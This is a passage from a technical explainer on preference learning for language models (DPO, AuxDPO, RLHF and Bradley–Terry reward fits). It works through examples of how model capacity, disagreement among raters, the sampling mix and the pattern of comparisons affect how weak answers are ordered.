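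The paper credits AuxDPO with maintaining the correct ordering, but answer 3 is still more probable than answer 1. The two weaker answers are in the correct order only when the offsets used in training are included, and the model generates without them. AuxDPO fixed the choice of best answer and made the result independent of the counts, but no setting of this model can put the two weaker answers in the correct order.

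### Results on language models

Gopalan and colleagues also compared the methods on three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They measured ranking accuracy on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers, and on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each. For each MMLU-Pro question, they paired the correct option with an incorrect one. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy from the starting model after training on UltraFeedback, a dataset separate from both tests.

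| Model | MMLU-Pro, DPO | MMLU-Pro, AuxDPO | RewardBench 2, DPO | RewardBench 2, AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +8.2% | +14.3% | +14.3% | +32.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +6.3% | +12.5% | +14.1% | +43.3% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | +11.3% | +22.2% | −8.2% | +18.4% |

AuxDPO also beat DPO in all six cases where the team trained and tested on parts of the same dataset, though by less. The models also wrote better answers after AuxDPO than after DPO. Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly before preference training, 27.1% after DPO on UltraFeedback and 39.3% after AuxDPO. AuxDPO needs about 82 GiB of memory on most of the GPUs, compared with about 29 GiB for DPO.

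None of these tests measures how a model orders weak answers. An MMLU-Pro question has nine wrong options, but the team compared them only with the right one, so a model could rank the wrong options in reverse and get the same score.

### From one parameter to billions

The theory behind AuxDPO treats the model's implicit rewards as a flat surface around the reference model. Gopalan and colleagues prove that this approximation is accurate when β is large enough to keep the trained model close to the reference model. At the common setting of β = 0.1, the trained model can move much further away.

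The reversal in the example doesn't depend on this approximation. The margins in the first table are exact at any β, and only the product βθ affects the loss. With β = 0.1 and the uneven counts, θ would be about 4, and the model would produce answer 1 about 98% of the time and the best answer less than 0.1% of the time. AuxDPO's result relies on the approximation, however. For large β, the θ that maximizes the RLHF objective is close to −1/(2β), and AuxDPO finds that value. At β = 1 the formula gives −0.5, but the true optimum is about −1, so AuxDPO moved θ in the right direction and only about half as far as the optimum.

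A bigger question is whether a large network has too few parameters in the relevant sense. The DPO loss depends only on the answers in the training data, but Gopalan and colleagues compare the parameters with all possible answers when they argue that there are too few. Their version of UltraFeedback has about 340,000 pairs, or at most 680,000 answers, and the largest model they trained has about 8 billion parameters, which is nearly 12,000 for each answer.

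If the gradients of all those answers are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, some small change to the parameters could produce any set of implicit rewards on the training answers. The model could then match the true rewards on every training pair, so the failure in the example couldn't occur on those pairs. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. One of their proofs allows for an error from limited expressiveness, measured as the worst case over the pairs in the dataset. They assume, without measuring it, that this error will be small for networks with more parameters than necessary.

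Having many parameters doesn't guarantee that a model can put the answers in the right order. Similar answers can have nearly parallel gradients, so separating their scores might take a far larger change to the parameters than one pass of training makes. Even a model that fits every training pair can misorder answers outside the training data.

The same count makes AuxDPO's results harder to interpret. If the gradients are independent, only zero offsets meet the condition, and AuxDPO becomes ordinary DPO. For large models, the team enforced the condition only approximately, one batch at a time, and added a term to keep the offsets from shrinking to zero. The measured gains on language models may come partly from an effect of these loosely constrained offsets other than the correction that the theory describes.

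Experiments that limit the model give more direct evidence. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and used another model's scores as the true reward. When they froze the first half of the network's layers and gave RLHF a perfect reward model, RLHF did better than an online version of DPO, which collects new pairs during training. When they trained the whole language model but restricted the reward model to its last layers, DPO did better. They also proved that online sampling can't always close the gap between DPO and RLHF when the language model is the limited part.

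Shi and colleagues explain why the language model is more likely than a reward model of the same size to lack the capacity it needs. A reward model only has to score a finished answer. The ideal language model has to choose each token according to how good the finished answer is likely to be, which depends on both the reward and how the reference model tends to continue the text. That is a more complicated function to learn, even if the reward itself is simple.

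Gopalan and colleagues also varied the number of trainable parameters. Accuracy generally rose as they unfroze more of the network, but improved little beyond 75%. AuxDPO had a clear advantage when they trained only the last layer or a small adapter. This fits their explanation, although extra trainable parameters could help for other reasons. AuxDPO also did better when they trained every parameter, where a shortage of capacity is least likely.

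Neither team reports the order among rejected answers. A restricted network plausibly gets some pairs wrong to fit others, as in the example, but the experiments don't establish that those pairs are usually at the bottom. With different counts, the network in the example gets the order at the top wrong instead.

### A bad answer missing from the data

Greater capacity doesn't help with answers that no pair contains. Zhang and Ranganath describe a case with three answers, *a*, *b* and *c*, where *a* is better than *b* and both are far better than *c*. The reference model produces only *a* and *b*, and all the training pairs come from its outputs, so *c* never appears in the data. A model can then have a lower DPO loss than the reference model even if it produces *c* most of the time, as long as it makes *a* more probable than *b* in the right proportion.

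Suppose the reference model assigns a probability of about 60% to answer a, 40% to b and one in a million to c, and that 80% of raters prefer a to b. With β at 1, the loss is lowest when a is six times as probable as b. This is true of a model with about 86% for a and 14% for b, and also of one with 6% for a, 1% for b and 93% for c. Both have a loss of 0.50, the lowest possible on this data, compared with 0.69 for the reference model. In the second model, the worst answer, c, ranks first by both probability and implicit reward.

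The RLHF objective would distinguish these models even if the reward model had no information about c. The KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.16 for the first model and 12.6 for the second, so the penalty rules out the second unless the reward model gives c a very high score. In DPO, the β · log Z term, the only one that covers every possible answer, cancels out, so the penalty remains only in the implicit rewards of the answers being compared. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) notes that calculating the optimal policy precisely requires knowing all the available answers, and a dataset of pairs contains only a few of them.

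Zhang and Ranganath's example shows that DPO's loss permits this outcome, but not that training leads to it. Training starts from the reference model, which makes c extremely unlikely, and nothing in the loss favours c in particular. Still, Cho and colleagues found that probability can move to answers nobody compared, which is a reason for some concern.

Drawing new pairs from the model during training would bring c into the data once it became common, but a lower loss still wouldn't guarantee a better model. Zhang and Ranganath show this with a second example, in which raters prefer a to b 90% of the time and b to c 60% of the time. The reference model gives a, b and c probabilities of 10%, 50% and 40%. Each pair has one answer from the current model and one from the reference model.

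| Model | Probabilities of a, b and c | DPO loss | Win rate against the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10%, 50%, 40% | 0.693 | 50% |
| First alternative | 10%, 60%, 30% | 0.686 | 51% |
| Second alternative | 80%, 0.1%, 19.9% | 0.860 | 78% |

The losses and win rates in the table follow from the stated probabilities with β at 1. The paper's figures differ, but they also give the first alternative the lower loss and the lower win rate. The first alternative only widens the gap between the two weak answers, in the right direction. The second alternative produces the best answer eight times as often as the reference model but puts the two weak answers in the wrong order by a wide margin. Comparisons of b with c make up only about 10% of its pairs but contribute almost 40% of its loss.

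## How a third answer reorders two others when raters disagree

The comparison counts mattered in the three-answer example because the model was too simple to represent the true rewards. They can also matter when a model can give every answer any score. If raters want different things, a single set of scores may not be able to match all their choices, and the best fit then depends on which answers developers sample. The order of two weak answers can reverse because a third answer appears more often in the data, even with unlimited labels on every pair.

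### Two groups of raters

Suppose that 60% of raters rank three answers C, B, A from best to worst, the other 40% rank them A, C, B, and every rater always chooses according to their own ranking. Then all raters prefer C to B, 60% prefer C to A, and 60% prefer B to A. Majority votes on the three pairs give the order C, B, A, so B and A are the weaker answers by that standard.

Developers sample A and B equally often, and C more or less often than that. They draw the two members of each pair independently, collect unlimited labels and fit Bradley–Terry scores. Write D(y) for answer y's share of the samples and P(y, z) for the share of raters who prefer y to z. Two copies of the same answer count as a tie, so P(y, y) is one half. The average loss is

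−sum over y and z of D(y) · D(z) · P(y, z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z))

and its slope with respect to r(y) is

D(y) · sum over z of D(z) · [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z)]

At the best fit the slope is zero for every answer, which means that

sum over z of D(z) · P(y, z) = sum over z of D(z) · σ(r(y) − r(z))

The left side is the average win rate of y, the chance that a random rater prefers it to a randomly sampled answer. The right side is the win rate that the fitted scores predict, which is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer. The answer with the higher average win rate must therefore have the higher score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the fitting condition to work by Zermelo that predates Bradley and Terry's. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied this ordering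 result to RLHF.

If C has a share s of the samples, A and B have (1 − s)/2 each, and their average win rates are

A: (1 − s)/2 · 0.5 + (1 − s)/2 · 0.4 + s · 0.4 = 0.45 − 0.05s

B: (1 − s)/2 · 0.6 + (1 − s)/2 · 0.5 + s · 0 = 0.55 − 0.55s

The two are equal at s = 0.2. Once C makes up more than 20% of the samples, A ranks above B.

| Share of C | Average win rate of A | Average win rate of B | Fitted margin of B over A | Predicted chance that B beats A |
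|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 49.5% | 0.21 | 55% |
| 20% | 44.0% | 44.0% | 0 | 50% |
| 33% | 43.3% | 36.7% | −0.31 | 42% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 27.5% | −0.76 | 32% |

In every row, 60% of raters prefer B to A, and C ranks first. The order of A and B changes because B always loses to C, while A beats C 40% of the time, so each additional comparison with C lowers B's score more than A's.

If raters shared one scale and differed only by Bradley–Terry noise, the scores could fit every pair exactly and the shares would not matter. An agreement rate, such as the one for InstructGPT's labelers, doesn't show whether raters disagree because of noise or because they want different things.

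The shares can also change during a project. A language model will produce C more often as it improves, so a second round of sampling could reverse the order of A and B even if no rater changes their mind.

The link between scores and win rates depends on the answers in each pair being drawn independently. *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity* (2025) reports that win-rate methods did badly when strong items mostly met strong ones and weak items mostly met weak ones. Each item's win rate then reflected its record against its usual opponents rather than its place in the whole ranking.

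### User types

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that DPO's implicit reward also orders answers by average win rate, given enough data. The paper divides raters into user types, each with its own reward function. Raters of each type follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the share of all raters who prefer one answer to another is the average of the types' win probabilities.

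Their standard for a good answer is its average reward across types. Average win rate can order answers differently because the logistic function flattens out at large reward differences. A type that prefers an answer by 4 points already chooses it 98% of the time, so a preference of 10 points would barely raise the answer's win rate further.

In their example, two equally common types have these rewards for three answers.

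| Answer | First type | Second type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Answers 1 and 2 have equal shares of the samples. When answer 3's share rises from 2% to 4%, DPO switches from ranking answer 2 first to ranking answer 1 first. This small change is enough because raters are almost evenly split between answers 1 and 2, with 50.2% preferring answer 2. Answer 1 beats answer 3 57.5% of the time, while answer 2 beats it only 52.0% of the time. By the formula above, the order switches when answer 3's share reaches about 3.7%. Here the worst answer by average reward reorders the best two, whereas in the A-B-C example the best answer reorders the weak ones.

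In another of the paper's examples, one type of reader strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, 1 compared with 1.33 for each of the others, but DPO ranks them first because they win about 50.3% of comparisons with either alternative.

Shirali and colleagues used Pew Research Center surveys to see how often real preferences allow such changes. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The team treated the options as candidate answers and estimated each option's reward among Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned to neither party. When the options were sampled equally, the third had the highest average win rate, although each group ranked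 it second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. Moving 20% of the sampling from some options to others changed which option had the highest win rate.

A different sampling mix could change the ranking in 306 (20%) of 1,519 questions from 19 surveys. The first choice could change in 136 of them, and only options below first place could change order in the other 170. Those 170 questions are the study's closest measure of how weak answers reorder, though survey options are not a language model's outputs and the rewards are estimates. In half of the 306 cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling was enough to change the ranking. In the A-B-C example, shifting about 13% is enough when starting from equal shares.

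### Several wordings of one answer

Developers may change the mix of answers without meaning to, because a language model often gives the same answer in different words. Suppose a candidate set contains two wordings of A, two of B and one of C. C's share is 20%, and A and B tie. Adding a second wording of C raises its share to a third and puts A ahead of B, although it provides no new information about what raters want.

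Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, tested this with descriptions of Paris. They used GPT-4o mini both to write the descriptions and to play three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. After they added near-duplicates to the data, the topic with the highest average reward changed from romance to art. They present this as one constructed case and draw no conclusion about how common near-duplicates are in practice.

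Their remedy weights each answer by the fraction of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other sampled answer. Near-duplicates then share one weight, and the rewards of the three topics stayed roughly the same when the team added near-duplicates. The method needs a measure of distance between answers, such as the distance between their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), but no information about raters.

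The weighting makes the order stable, but the order can still disagree with the majority. If A, B and C each represent an equally large region, C's weight is one third no matter how many copies of it there are, and A always ranks above B. Halpern and colleagues similarly note that the guarantee holds only relative to the chosen measure of distance.

### What the remedies need to know about raters

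Recovering average reward takes information that most preference datasets lack. Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons can't determine how answers rank by average reward, however many are collected. They propose three remedies, which require different amounts of extra data.

The least demanding needs only pairs of comparisons that the same person labelled. If everyone had the same preferences, a person's choice on one pair would reveal nothing about their choice on another. How much it does reveal can be used to estimate V, the variance across types in the true margin between two answers. The method then replaces DPO's predicted win chance, σ(m), with

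σ(m) + (a/2) · σ''(m) · V

where m is the margin in implicit reward, σ'' is the second derivative of the logistic function, and a sets the strength of the correction. Ordinary DPO has a = 0. The correction moves the predicted win chance toward one half when types disagree, so a narrow majority no longer has to mean a small average margin. It is an approximation, but in a small artificial test with a = 1 it favoured the answers with the highest average reward, where DPO favoured a compromise.

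Another remedy needs a label from every user type on every pair, and trains only on pairs where all the types agree. With K types, the chance that all of them choose y, divided by the chance that all choose z, is

exp(K · average margin between y and z)

Multiplying DPO's margin by K therefore recovers the average reward exactly, given enough data, but the method discards every disputed label. The team proves that with more than three types, any loss of this kind that recovers the average reward must do the same. If each rater always gives the same answer for a given pair, as in the A-B-C example, the two groups agree only that C is better than B, and the method would have no data on A.

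Shirali and colleagues tested this version on Llama 3 8B with simulated raters who preferred long, short or medium-length text. Agreement with the average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for the reward model and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO's implicit reward. To build the training data, they kept drawing labels for each pair until all three types of rater agreed, which would be expensive with real people. The figures cover all test pairs and don't separate out the weak ones.

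The remaining option is to train a separate reward model for each type of rater, average the models' scores, relabel the data with the averages and run DPO. This uses disputed labels, but developers have to know each rater's type and train and store several models.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' method needs no information about raters. Their model estimates a range of possible scores for each answer, and developers can rank answers by the low end of that range. They tested it on HH-RLHF, where some labels reward helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on 25% of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Ranking by the lowest 1% of the range reduced this to 13% in the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The method doesn't recover average reward, because it is designed to penalize answers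 that divide raters.

### Whether the new order is wrong

Ranking by average win rate is a respectable way to settle a disagreement. It is a form of the Borda count, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. With equal shares, it gives the same order as awarding two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. C averages 1.6 points, A 0.8 and B 0.6.

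One argument for putting A above B is that the 40% who prefer A place it two ranks above B, while the 60% who prefer B place it only one rank above A. The Borda count treats the number of answers in between as a rough sign of how strong a preference is. Raising C's share gives more weight to the gap that C fills. Halpern and colleagues note that the rule tends to favour widely acceptable answers over divisive ones, and that critics think this gives bland answers an advantage. In this example, however, the rule favours A, the divisive answer, over B because nobody prefers B to C.

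Whether the fitted order is wrong depends on the standard. By majority vote, B belongs above A, so the order is wrong when C's share exceeds 20%. By a Borda count that weights the three answers equally, A belongs above B, so the order is wrong when C's share is below 20%. By average reward, the rankings alone don't determine which answer belongs higher. If the 60% of raters who prefer B do so by 1 point and the 40% who prefer A do so by 3, A's average is 0.6 points higher, but if both groups prefer their choice by 1 point, B's average is 0.2 points higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that average win rate gives the same order as average reward if raters' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer.

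No rule for combining raters' preferences avoids the problem entirely. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow to RLHF. Arrow proved that, with three or more answers, only a rule that follows a single rater can always produce a consistent ranking, match unanimous preferences and order each pair based solely on what raters think of those two answers. Majority voting meets the last two conditions but can produce a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

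When the majority's preferences don't form a cycle, developers can aim for the majority's order directly. Halpern and colleagues point out that if developers replace each pair's labels with the majority's choice before fitting, the model ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the A-B-C example, C wins two contests, B one and A none, whatever the sampling mix. However, finding the majority requires several raters per pair. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) instead changes the loss, using smooth approximations of this rule and of another that picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest judgements. The paper tests these losses only in controlled synthetic experiments.

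### A unanimous pair in the wrong order

If every rater prefers one answer to another, all these standards agree on the order. A fully flexible model also ranks the two correctly at any sampling mix, because the preferred answer does at least as well as the other against every third answer and wins their direct comparison. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) first proved that a restricted reward model can still rank them incorrectly.

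The failure was studied in linear reward models, which describe each answer by a few numerical features and score it by a weighted sum of them. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, note that four answers are enough to produce it. In the version below, two-thirds of raters judge answers by the sum of two features, and the other third prefer a low first feature. Every pair of answers appears equally often.

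| Answer | Features | Value to the majority | Value to the minority | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2, 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.87 |
| Q | 1, 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.53 |
| R | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | −0.002, 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.002 | −0.0002 |

Everyone prefers S to R, but the model ranks R higher. S and R are the two weakest answers in the majority's ranking (P, Q, S, R). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes Ge and colleagues' original six-answer version, where the misordered pair is also at the bottom of the majority's ranking.

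The Bradley–Terry fit gives the two features weights of about 0.35 and 0.18. Equal weights would put all four answers in the majority's order, so this model can produce the right order, unlike the one-parameter model in the earlier example. But R and S have almost the same features, so their comparison adds about 0.693 to the loss whichever comes first. The disputed pairs differ far more, so they largely determine the weights. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this to a limited budget. Disagreement penalises large margins, which limits the size of the weights, and the pairs that are most common or differ most have the most influence on how training sets the weights within that limit.

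The same failure can occur with more complex reward models. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with suitably bounded parameters and one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. In the polynomial proof, the reward model again reverses the bottom two answers of the majority's ranking, while in the network proof it reverses the second and third from the bottom. Both proofs fix the size of the model first and then choose answers on which it fails. They use eight answers for polynomials of degree two and 27 for networks of width two. The proofs don't show how often a large reward model fails on ordinary candidate sets.

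Large groups of raters seldom agree unanimously, but Hollender and Kraiczy point out that the raters can also represent a few written principles. If those principles are helpfulness and low toxicity, an answer that is worse than another on both could still get the higher reward. Ge and colleagues avoid this with a voting rule that enforces unanimous preferences, but it does not work by minimising a loss. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual training and change the data. They prove that, under some further assumptions, a linear model respects unanimous preferences if the answers in every pair differ by the same amount and the differences point in all directions equally often. Even then, the model can rank disputed pairs against the majority.

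## What the pattern of comparisons can and cannot determine

Even if raters share one scale of quality and a model can give every answer any score, the labels may not determine the order of two weak answers. Whether they do depends on which pairs the raters compared and how one-sided the results were. A comparison graph has a point for each answer and a link between each pair that raters compared. In the Moon example, comparing only A with C and B with D did not determine the order because the graph was in two pieces. A graph in one piece can also fail to determine the order of the weak answers.

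### Scores as a ratio of wins to losses

Pukdee and colleagues start from the data rather than from true scores. Suppose that preferred answers come from one source, rejected answers come from another, and the two draws for a prompt are independent. Write W(y) for the share of preferred answers that are y, and L(y) for the share of rejected answers that are y. Among the pairs that contain y and z, y is the preferred answer with probability

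P(y beats z) = W(y) · L(z) / (W(y) · L(z) + W(z) · L(y))

Dividing the top and bottom by L(y) · L(z) gives the Bradley–Terry formula, with the score

r(y) = log(W(y)/L(y))

An answer's learned score is therefore the log of the ratio of how often it is preferred to how often it is rejected. The shares below are invented for illustration.

| Answer | Share of preferred answers | Share of rejected answers | Score |
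|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | 1.79 |
| B | 25% | 20% | 0.22 |
| C | 10% | 30% | −1.10 |
| D | 5% | 40% | −2.08 |

The scores of weak answers depend on their rare wins. If four percentage points of the preferred answers shifted from D to A, A's score would rise by only 0.06, while D's would fall by 1.6.

The score measures quality only as far as the two sources differ in quality. A terrible answer that makes up 0.1% of both columns would score 0, above C and D, because the bad source produces it no more often than the good one.

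Independence is sufficient but not necessary for the Bradley–Terry model to hold. When raters label two answers from the same language model, wins and losses usually aren't independent, and W(y)/L(y) becomes the odds of y's average win rate. With the Moon example's true scores and equal sampling, the logs of these odds are 1.48, −0.03, −0.43 and −0.85. The order is right, but the margin shrinks from 3 to 2.33 between A and D, and from 0.5 to 0.42 between C and D. A Bradley–Terry fit would recover the true margins. Sun and colleagues propose a simpler alternative, which trains a classifier to predict whether a single answer won or lost and so learns the log odds instead.

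Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley–Terry model may fit badly when someone writes the preferred answer by editing the rejected one, which makes the two answers strongly dependent.

### Answers that only ever lose

If C and D appear only as rejected answers, W is zero for both, so both scores are minus infinity and their difference is undefined. This can happen when developers pair a strong model's answers with a weak model's, because the strong model may never generate the weak model's answers.

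Ford proved in 1957 that finite and unique best-fitting scores exist if and only if, for every division of the answers into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other (recounted in Han, Luo and Xu, 2026, *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*). The condition fails only when raters never compared some group with the rest, or never preferred any of its members to any of the rest (*Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, 2022).

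Suppose that raters always prefer A to C and A to D, and never compare C with D. The loss keeps falling as the scores of C and D fall, so training never reaches an optimum, and the order of C and D depends on incidental details. For example, if each answer has its own score and C has lost to A twice as often as D has, gradient descent lowers C's score faster, and D's lead over C approaches log 2, or about 0.69. C ends up last because raters saw it more often, even if D is the worse answer.

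Labeling direct comparisons of C and D would solve this. If each sometimes beats the other, the estimated gap between them is finite, even though neither ever beats A.

Small samples can produce the same problem even when weak answers sometimes win. If C loses to A 95% of the time and D loses to A 98% of the time, there is a 49% chance that both lose every comparison when each has ten. With 100 each, the probability that D loses every one is still 0.98^100, or about 13%. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) adds up such terms over all compared pairs to bound the chance that, in at least one pair, one answer never wins. If C wins at least once and D never does, D still ranks below C, but the data don't determine the size of the gap.

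Another way to order answers that always lose is to record how strongly raters preferred the winner. If a rater strongly prefers A to D but only slightly prefers A to C, C is probably better than D. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses signals such as response time, since people tend to choose faster when their preference is strong. It sorts comparisons by speed and trains the reward model to give the faster choices wider margins. Speed also varies with the rater and the difficulty of the task, so it sorts only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those made by one rater. In tests with simulated response times, it matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit with 61 to 83% of the data. Those tests used pairs of all qualities, not just weak ones.

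### Direct and indirect comparisons

With enough labels, comparisons with A determine the order of C and D, but inefficiently. The true margin is log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 between A and C and log(0.98/0.02) = 3.89 between A and D, so C is better than D by 0.95.

With n comparisons of a pair in which one answer wins with probability p, the squared standard error of the estimated margin is about

1 / (n · p · (1 − p))

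Han and colleagues extend this to whole graphs by treating the graph as an electrical network in which each link conducts in proportion to n · p · (1 − p). The squared standard error of the margin between two answers is then approximately the network's resistance between them. Along a single path, the resistances of the links add up. With 100 comparisons of each weak answer with A, the squared error is

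1/(100 · 0.95 · 0.05) + 1/(100 · 0.98 · 0.02) = 0.21 + 0.51 = 0.72

which gives a standard error of 0.85, almost as large as the gap itself. If raters compare C and D directly, C wins 72% of the time. With 100 such comparisons, the squared error is 1/(100 · 0.72 · 0.28) = 0.05 and the standard error is 0.22.

The indirect route needs about 1,450 comparisons on each link, or 2,900 in total, to match the precision of 100 direct comparisons. With 100 on each link, the 200 indirect comparisons are about as informative as seven direct ones, so adding them to the 100 direct comparisons reduces the standard error only from 0.223 to 0.216.

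The indirect comparisons are uninformative because A almost always wins. In 200 comparisons with A, C wins about five times and D about twice, and the order of C and D depends entirely on those few wins. D wins more often than C about 8% of the time, and they tie another 8%. With 100 direct comparisons between C and D, D comes out ahead less than once in 10,000 times.

An indirect route isn't always so inefficient. If raters compare each of C and D 100 times with an answer midway between them in quality, the standard error is 0.29. To match the direct route's precision, this route needs about 1.7 times as many comparisons per link.

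Sun and colleagues also find that p · (1 − p) limits how precisely a model can recover margins, and conclude that comparisons should be between answers fairly close in reward. But they also show that wider gaps make more labels correct. In one example with normally distributed answer quality, a tenfold increase in the variance of quality raises the share of correct labels from 67% to 84%. A label that is correct 98% of the time is also nearly always the same, so a dataset can have very accurate labels and still contain little information about its weak answers.

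The shape of the graph also affects how precisely two answers can be compared. Han and colleagues analyse graphs in which two items are each compared with every member of a large group, whose members are never compared with one another. If the two items are good answers, the group is 50 weak ones, and every link is equally informative, the resistance between two weak answers is 25 times that between the two good ones. With many comparisons per link, the standard error of the estimated score difference is therefore five times as large for the weak pair. Although every label involves a weak answer, the weak answers are ordered less precisely because the labels are spread over 50 of them.

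### What the accuracy bound says

Pukdee and colleagues combine these effects into a guarantee based on margin and connectivity. Connectivity measures how well the compared pairs cover the differences that matter on a test set. To define it, take two score functions f and g that the reward model could express, and call their difference h. The connectivity is the smallest possible value, over all such f and g, of

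(average of (h(y) − h(z))² over compared pairs) / (variance of h over test answers to the same prompt)

If this number is close to zero, two score functions can give nearly the same margins on every compared pair, and so fit the labels about equally well, but still score the test answers very differently.

When every answer has its own score, connectivity depends only on the comparison graph. For A, C and D, connectivity is 0 if raters compare only A with C, 1.5 if they divide their comparisons equally between A–C and A–D, and 3 if they divide them equally among all three pairs. The second value would be 1.5 whether A won 60% or 98% of its comparisons. The bound accounts for one-sided results only through a constant based on the most one-sided result the reward model could predict, so connectivity alone understates the advantage of comparing C with D directly.

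The guarantee requires that the reward model can express the true scores. With high probability, its accuracy is then at least the largest value, over all thresholds k above zero, of

(share of test pairs with a true margin of at least k) − E/k²

E is an upper bound on the average squared error of the learned margins. The bound shrinks with more comparisons or higher connectivity, and grows with the flexibility of the reward model. A pair with a true margin of at least k can end up in the wrong order only if its error is k or more. At most a fraction E/k² of pairs can have errors that large, because otherwise the average squared error would exceed E.

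In the Moon example, the six true margins are 3, 2.5, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. If E is 0.05, the best threshold is 0.5, which every pair meets, and the guaranteed accuracy is 1 − 0.05/0.25 = 80%. If connectivity falls to a quarter of its value, E rises to 0.2 and the best threshold becomes 1. B–C and C–D don't meet it, so only four of the six pairs count and the guaranteed accuracy drops to 67% − 20% = 47%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

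The bound is an average over test pairs, so it doesn't show where the errors are. An 80% guarantee still holds if one pair in six is wrong, and that pair could always be the two weakest answers.

### Tests on sixteen artificial items

Pukdee and colleagues tested both factors on their sixteen artificial items with known scores between −1 and 1. Each item served both as a prompt and as a possible answer. In the experiment with evenly spaced scores, described earlier, the smallest gap between scores was 0.125, so a single label on one of the closest pairs was correct 53% of the time.

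An experiment on connectivity kept the true scores r fixed and varied which answers appeared as rejected. An answer's chance of appearing as rejected was proportional to exp(α · r), with α between −16 and 16. Negative values of α give "easy negatives", rejected answers that mostly have low scores, and positive values give "hard negatives", which have high scores. For the labels to match the true scores, an answer's chance of appearing as preferred must be proportional to exp((α + 1) · r).

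At α = −16, both the rejected and the preferred answers are mostly weak. An item with a score of −1 appears as the rejected answer about 9 million times as often as an item with a score of 0, and as the preferred answer about 3 million times as often. Nearly all comparisons are therefore between the few worst items, while at α = 16 nearly all are between the few best. Connectivity was 0.03 at α = −16 and 0.006 at α = 16, compared with 3.3 for uniform sampling. It peaked at 3.97 at α = −0.5, where preferred answers lean toward high scores exactly as much as rejected answers lean toward low scores.

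Accuracy was consistently poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. The accuracy measure counts all pairs of items equally, so the runs with α = −16 may have ordered the weakest items well and the rest badly, but the paper doesn't report accuracy by rank. Its connectivity estimates are also least reliable at the extremes. Repeated estimates at α = −16 varied by almost as much as their average.

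In another test, they multiplied all the true scores by a constant and chose the rejected answers to maximise connectivity. Choosing answers this way always raised connectivity, but it improved accuracy only when the constant was large. With a small constant, the margins between scores were too narrow for better connectivity to help. For the same reason, better connectivity in the rest of the graph would not help to order two weak answers of nearly equal quality.

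### Four preference datasets

Pukdee and colleagues also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets. Each model was a linear reward head, which scores an answer by a weighted sum of the numbers in the answer's embedding. The embeddings came from an unchanged Llama 3.1 8B model. They tested all the reward models on the same UltraFeedback pairs, with new labels from a separate reward model.

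| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

They conclude that accuracy needs both wide margins and good connectivity. Stanford Human Preferences produced the narrowest margins but higher accuracy than the two safety-focused datasets, whose pairs cover the test distribution less well. UltraFeedback produced the highest accuracy, with wider margins but lower connectivity than Stanford Human Preferences.

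The pattern comes from only four datasets, and it isn't perfect. HH-RLHF beats PKU-SafeRLHF on both margin and connectivity but has slightly lower accuracy, although the difference is within the noise. UltraFeedback also had an advantage because it matched the test data. By the paper's definition, connectivity is exactly 1 when the training and test pairs follow the same distribution, so UltraFeedback's value of 0.0009 is surprisingly low. The measure depends on the least-covered direction in an embedding with thousands of dimensions, and 10,000 pairs may be too few to estimate it accurately.

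The margins in the table are also learned, while the theory is about true margins, which nobody can observe in real data. The experiment supports the idea that coverage matters for overall accuracy, but it doesn't measure the order of weak answers.

### Answers that never recur

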